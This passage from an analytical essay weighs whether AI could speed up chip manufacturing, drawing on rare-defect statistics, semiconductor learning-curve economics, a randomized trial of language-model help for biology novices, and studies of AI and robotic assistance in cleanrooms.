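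Rare defects are harder still, because a simulator that predicts the average hole correctly may not predict the one hole in a billion that fails to open. Engineers usually have to count such failures, which takes a minimum number of wafers that better analysis cannot reduce. Suppose a fault ruins one wafer in 100 on average. The probability of seeing no case of it in n wafers is about exp(−n/100), so a team needs about 300 wafers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. An AI that understood the cause might provoke the fault, for example by running a machine hotter than normal, but it would first have to suspect that the fault existed.

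The Samsung fab engineer who expects little growth from AGI bases his argument partly on faults of this kind. The argument is strongest for yield in volume production. Much of the earlier work, such as finding a recipe that etches a hole of the right shape, involves large, visible errors that a moderately accurate simulator can already help reduce.

### Learning from your own output and from others'

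Economists have measured the same process from the outside, by studying how costs fall as companies make more chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%, meaning that the cost of a chip fell by 20% each time a company doubled its total output to date. In symbols,

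c = c₁ × Q^(−0.32)

where c is the cost of a chip, Q is total output so far and c₁ is the cost of the first unit. Doubling Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.32), or 0.8.

They also found that a company learned three times as much from an additional chip of its own as from a competitor's. Suppose a leader has made 99 million chips and a newcomer one million. If the newcomer learned only from its own output, its cost would be about 4.4 times the leader's. If it also learned a third as much from each of the leader's chips as from one of its own, it would have the equivalent of 34 million chips' experience, and its cost would be 1.4 times the leader's.

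The spillovers were as strong between countries as within them. But the companies in the study were already making the same kind of memory, so the example applies to a newcomer that already has a fab, suppliers and engineers. In *Sematech* (1996), Irwin and Klenow summarise their earlier result by saying that most production knowledge stays inside the company, while a significant fraction reaches others.

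*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) estimates a similar learning rate for foundries, about 22%, using more recent industry data from 2004 to 2019. It finds that a foundry learns from making each product and carries some of that learning over to its other technologies. A newcomer with one product would miss the benefit of that carryover.

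The economists also find strong spillovers between countries, and their estimates of learning are much smaller if they leave these out. Their data cannot show how the knowledge travels, but they suspect that some of it spreads through customers who order from several foundries, equipment suppliers, licences, joint research and engineers who change jobs. Most of these channels require someone's cooperation, and the economists warn that companies can close them. Outside the United States, they found no country that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. This is a serious problem for the claim that an isolated newcomer could rediscover everything, although none of the newcomers they studied had a capable AI.

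A learning curve does not show what causes the learning. If costs fall only because workers repeat the same task, AI can do little except help run more wafers. But *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that deliberate efforts to improve yield caused the learning, and an AI might make those efforts more effective. At a learning rate of 20%, a company has to increase its total output about 8.6 times to halve its costs. At 30%, an increase of about 3.8 times would be enough. The company would still have to make chips to learn at either rate, and no one has published evidence that AI has raised the learning rate in a leading-edge fab.

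### Novices in a biology laboratory

Somebody also has to carry out the experiments. Davidson and Hadshar imagine AI systems directing workers through phones and cameras. The largest public test of anything similar took place in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the rest access to the internet alone.

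The participants had eight weeks for five tasks, among them using pipettes, growing human cells and producing a harmless stand-in for a virus. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. On the main measure, four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

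The participants with language models did better on some other measures. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimates that language models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

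Besides failing to teach manual skill, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials in one task. These are mistakes of written knowledge that better models could avoid. Yet both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource, which fits Collins's point that some physical skills are easier to pick up by watching than by reading.

These results are only a weak guide to fabs. The participants were beginners working alone, while a new fab would train its technicians and could hire experienced ones to supervise them. The participants also had to notice a problem and then describe or photograph it for the model. In a fab, machines do most of the delicate work and record readings, so an AI could detect many faults without anyone reporting them. But a technician's small mistake in a fab can spoil wafers that have already been in production for months. The models also date from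 mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system closer to a fab. One AI agent turns a user's plan into detailed instructions for each machine in a cleanroom. Another follows the user's work through a mixed-reality headset and predicts the next step. The user doesn't have to type questions with gloves on, and the AI can see mistakes the user has not noticed.

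Even without a clever AI, robots can reduce the number of samples an experiment needs by doing the same thing every time. *Robotic chip-scale nanofabrication for superior consistency* (2025) reports that using a robot to develop the resist on small research chips reduced the variation between chips to about the variation within one chip. The uncertainty in an average result falls with the square root of the number of samples, so if a robot halves the random variation, engineers can get the same precision from a quarter as many samples. Large fabs already automate this step, so the benefit would go mainly to small laboratories and newcomers that still handle their test pieces by hand.
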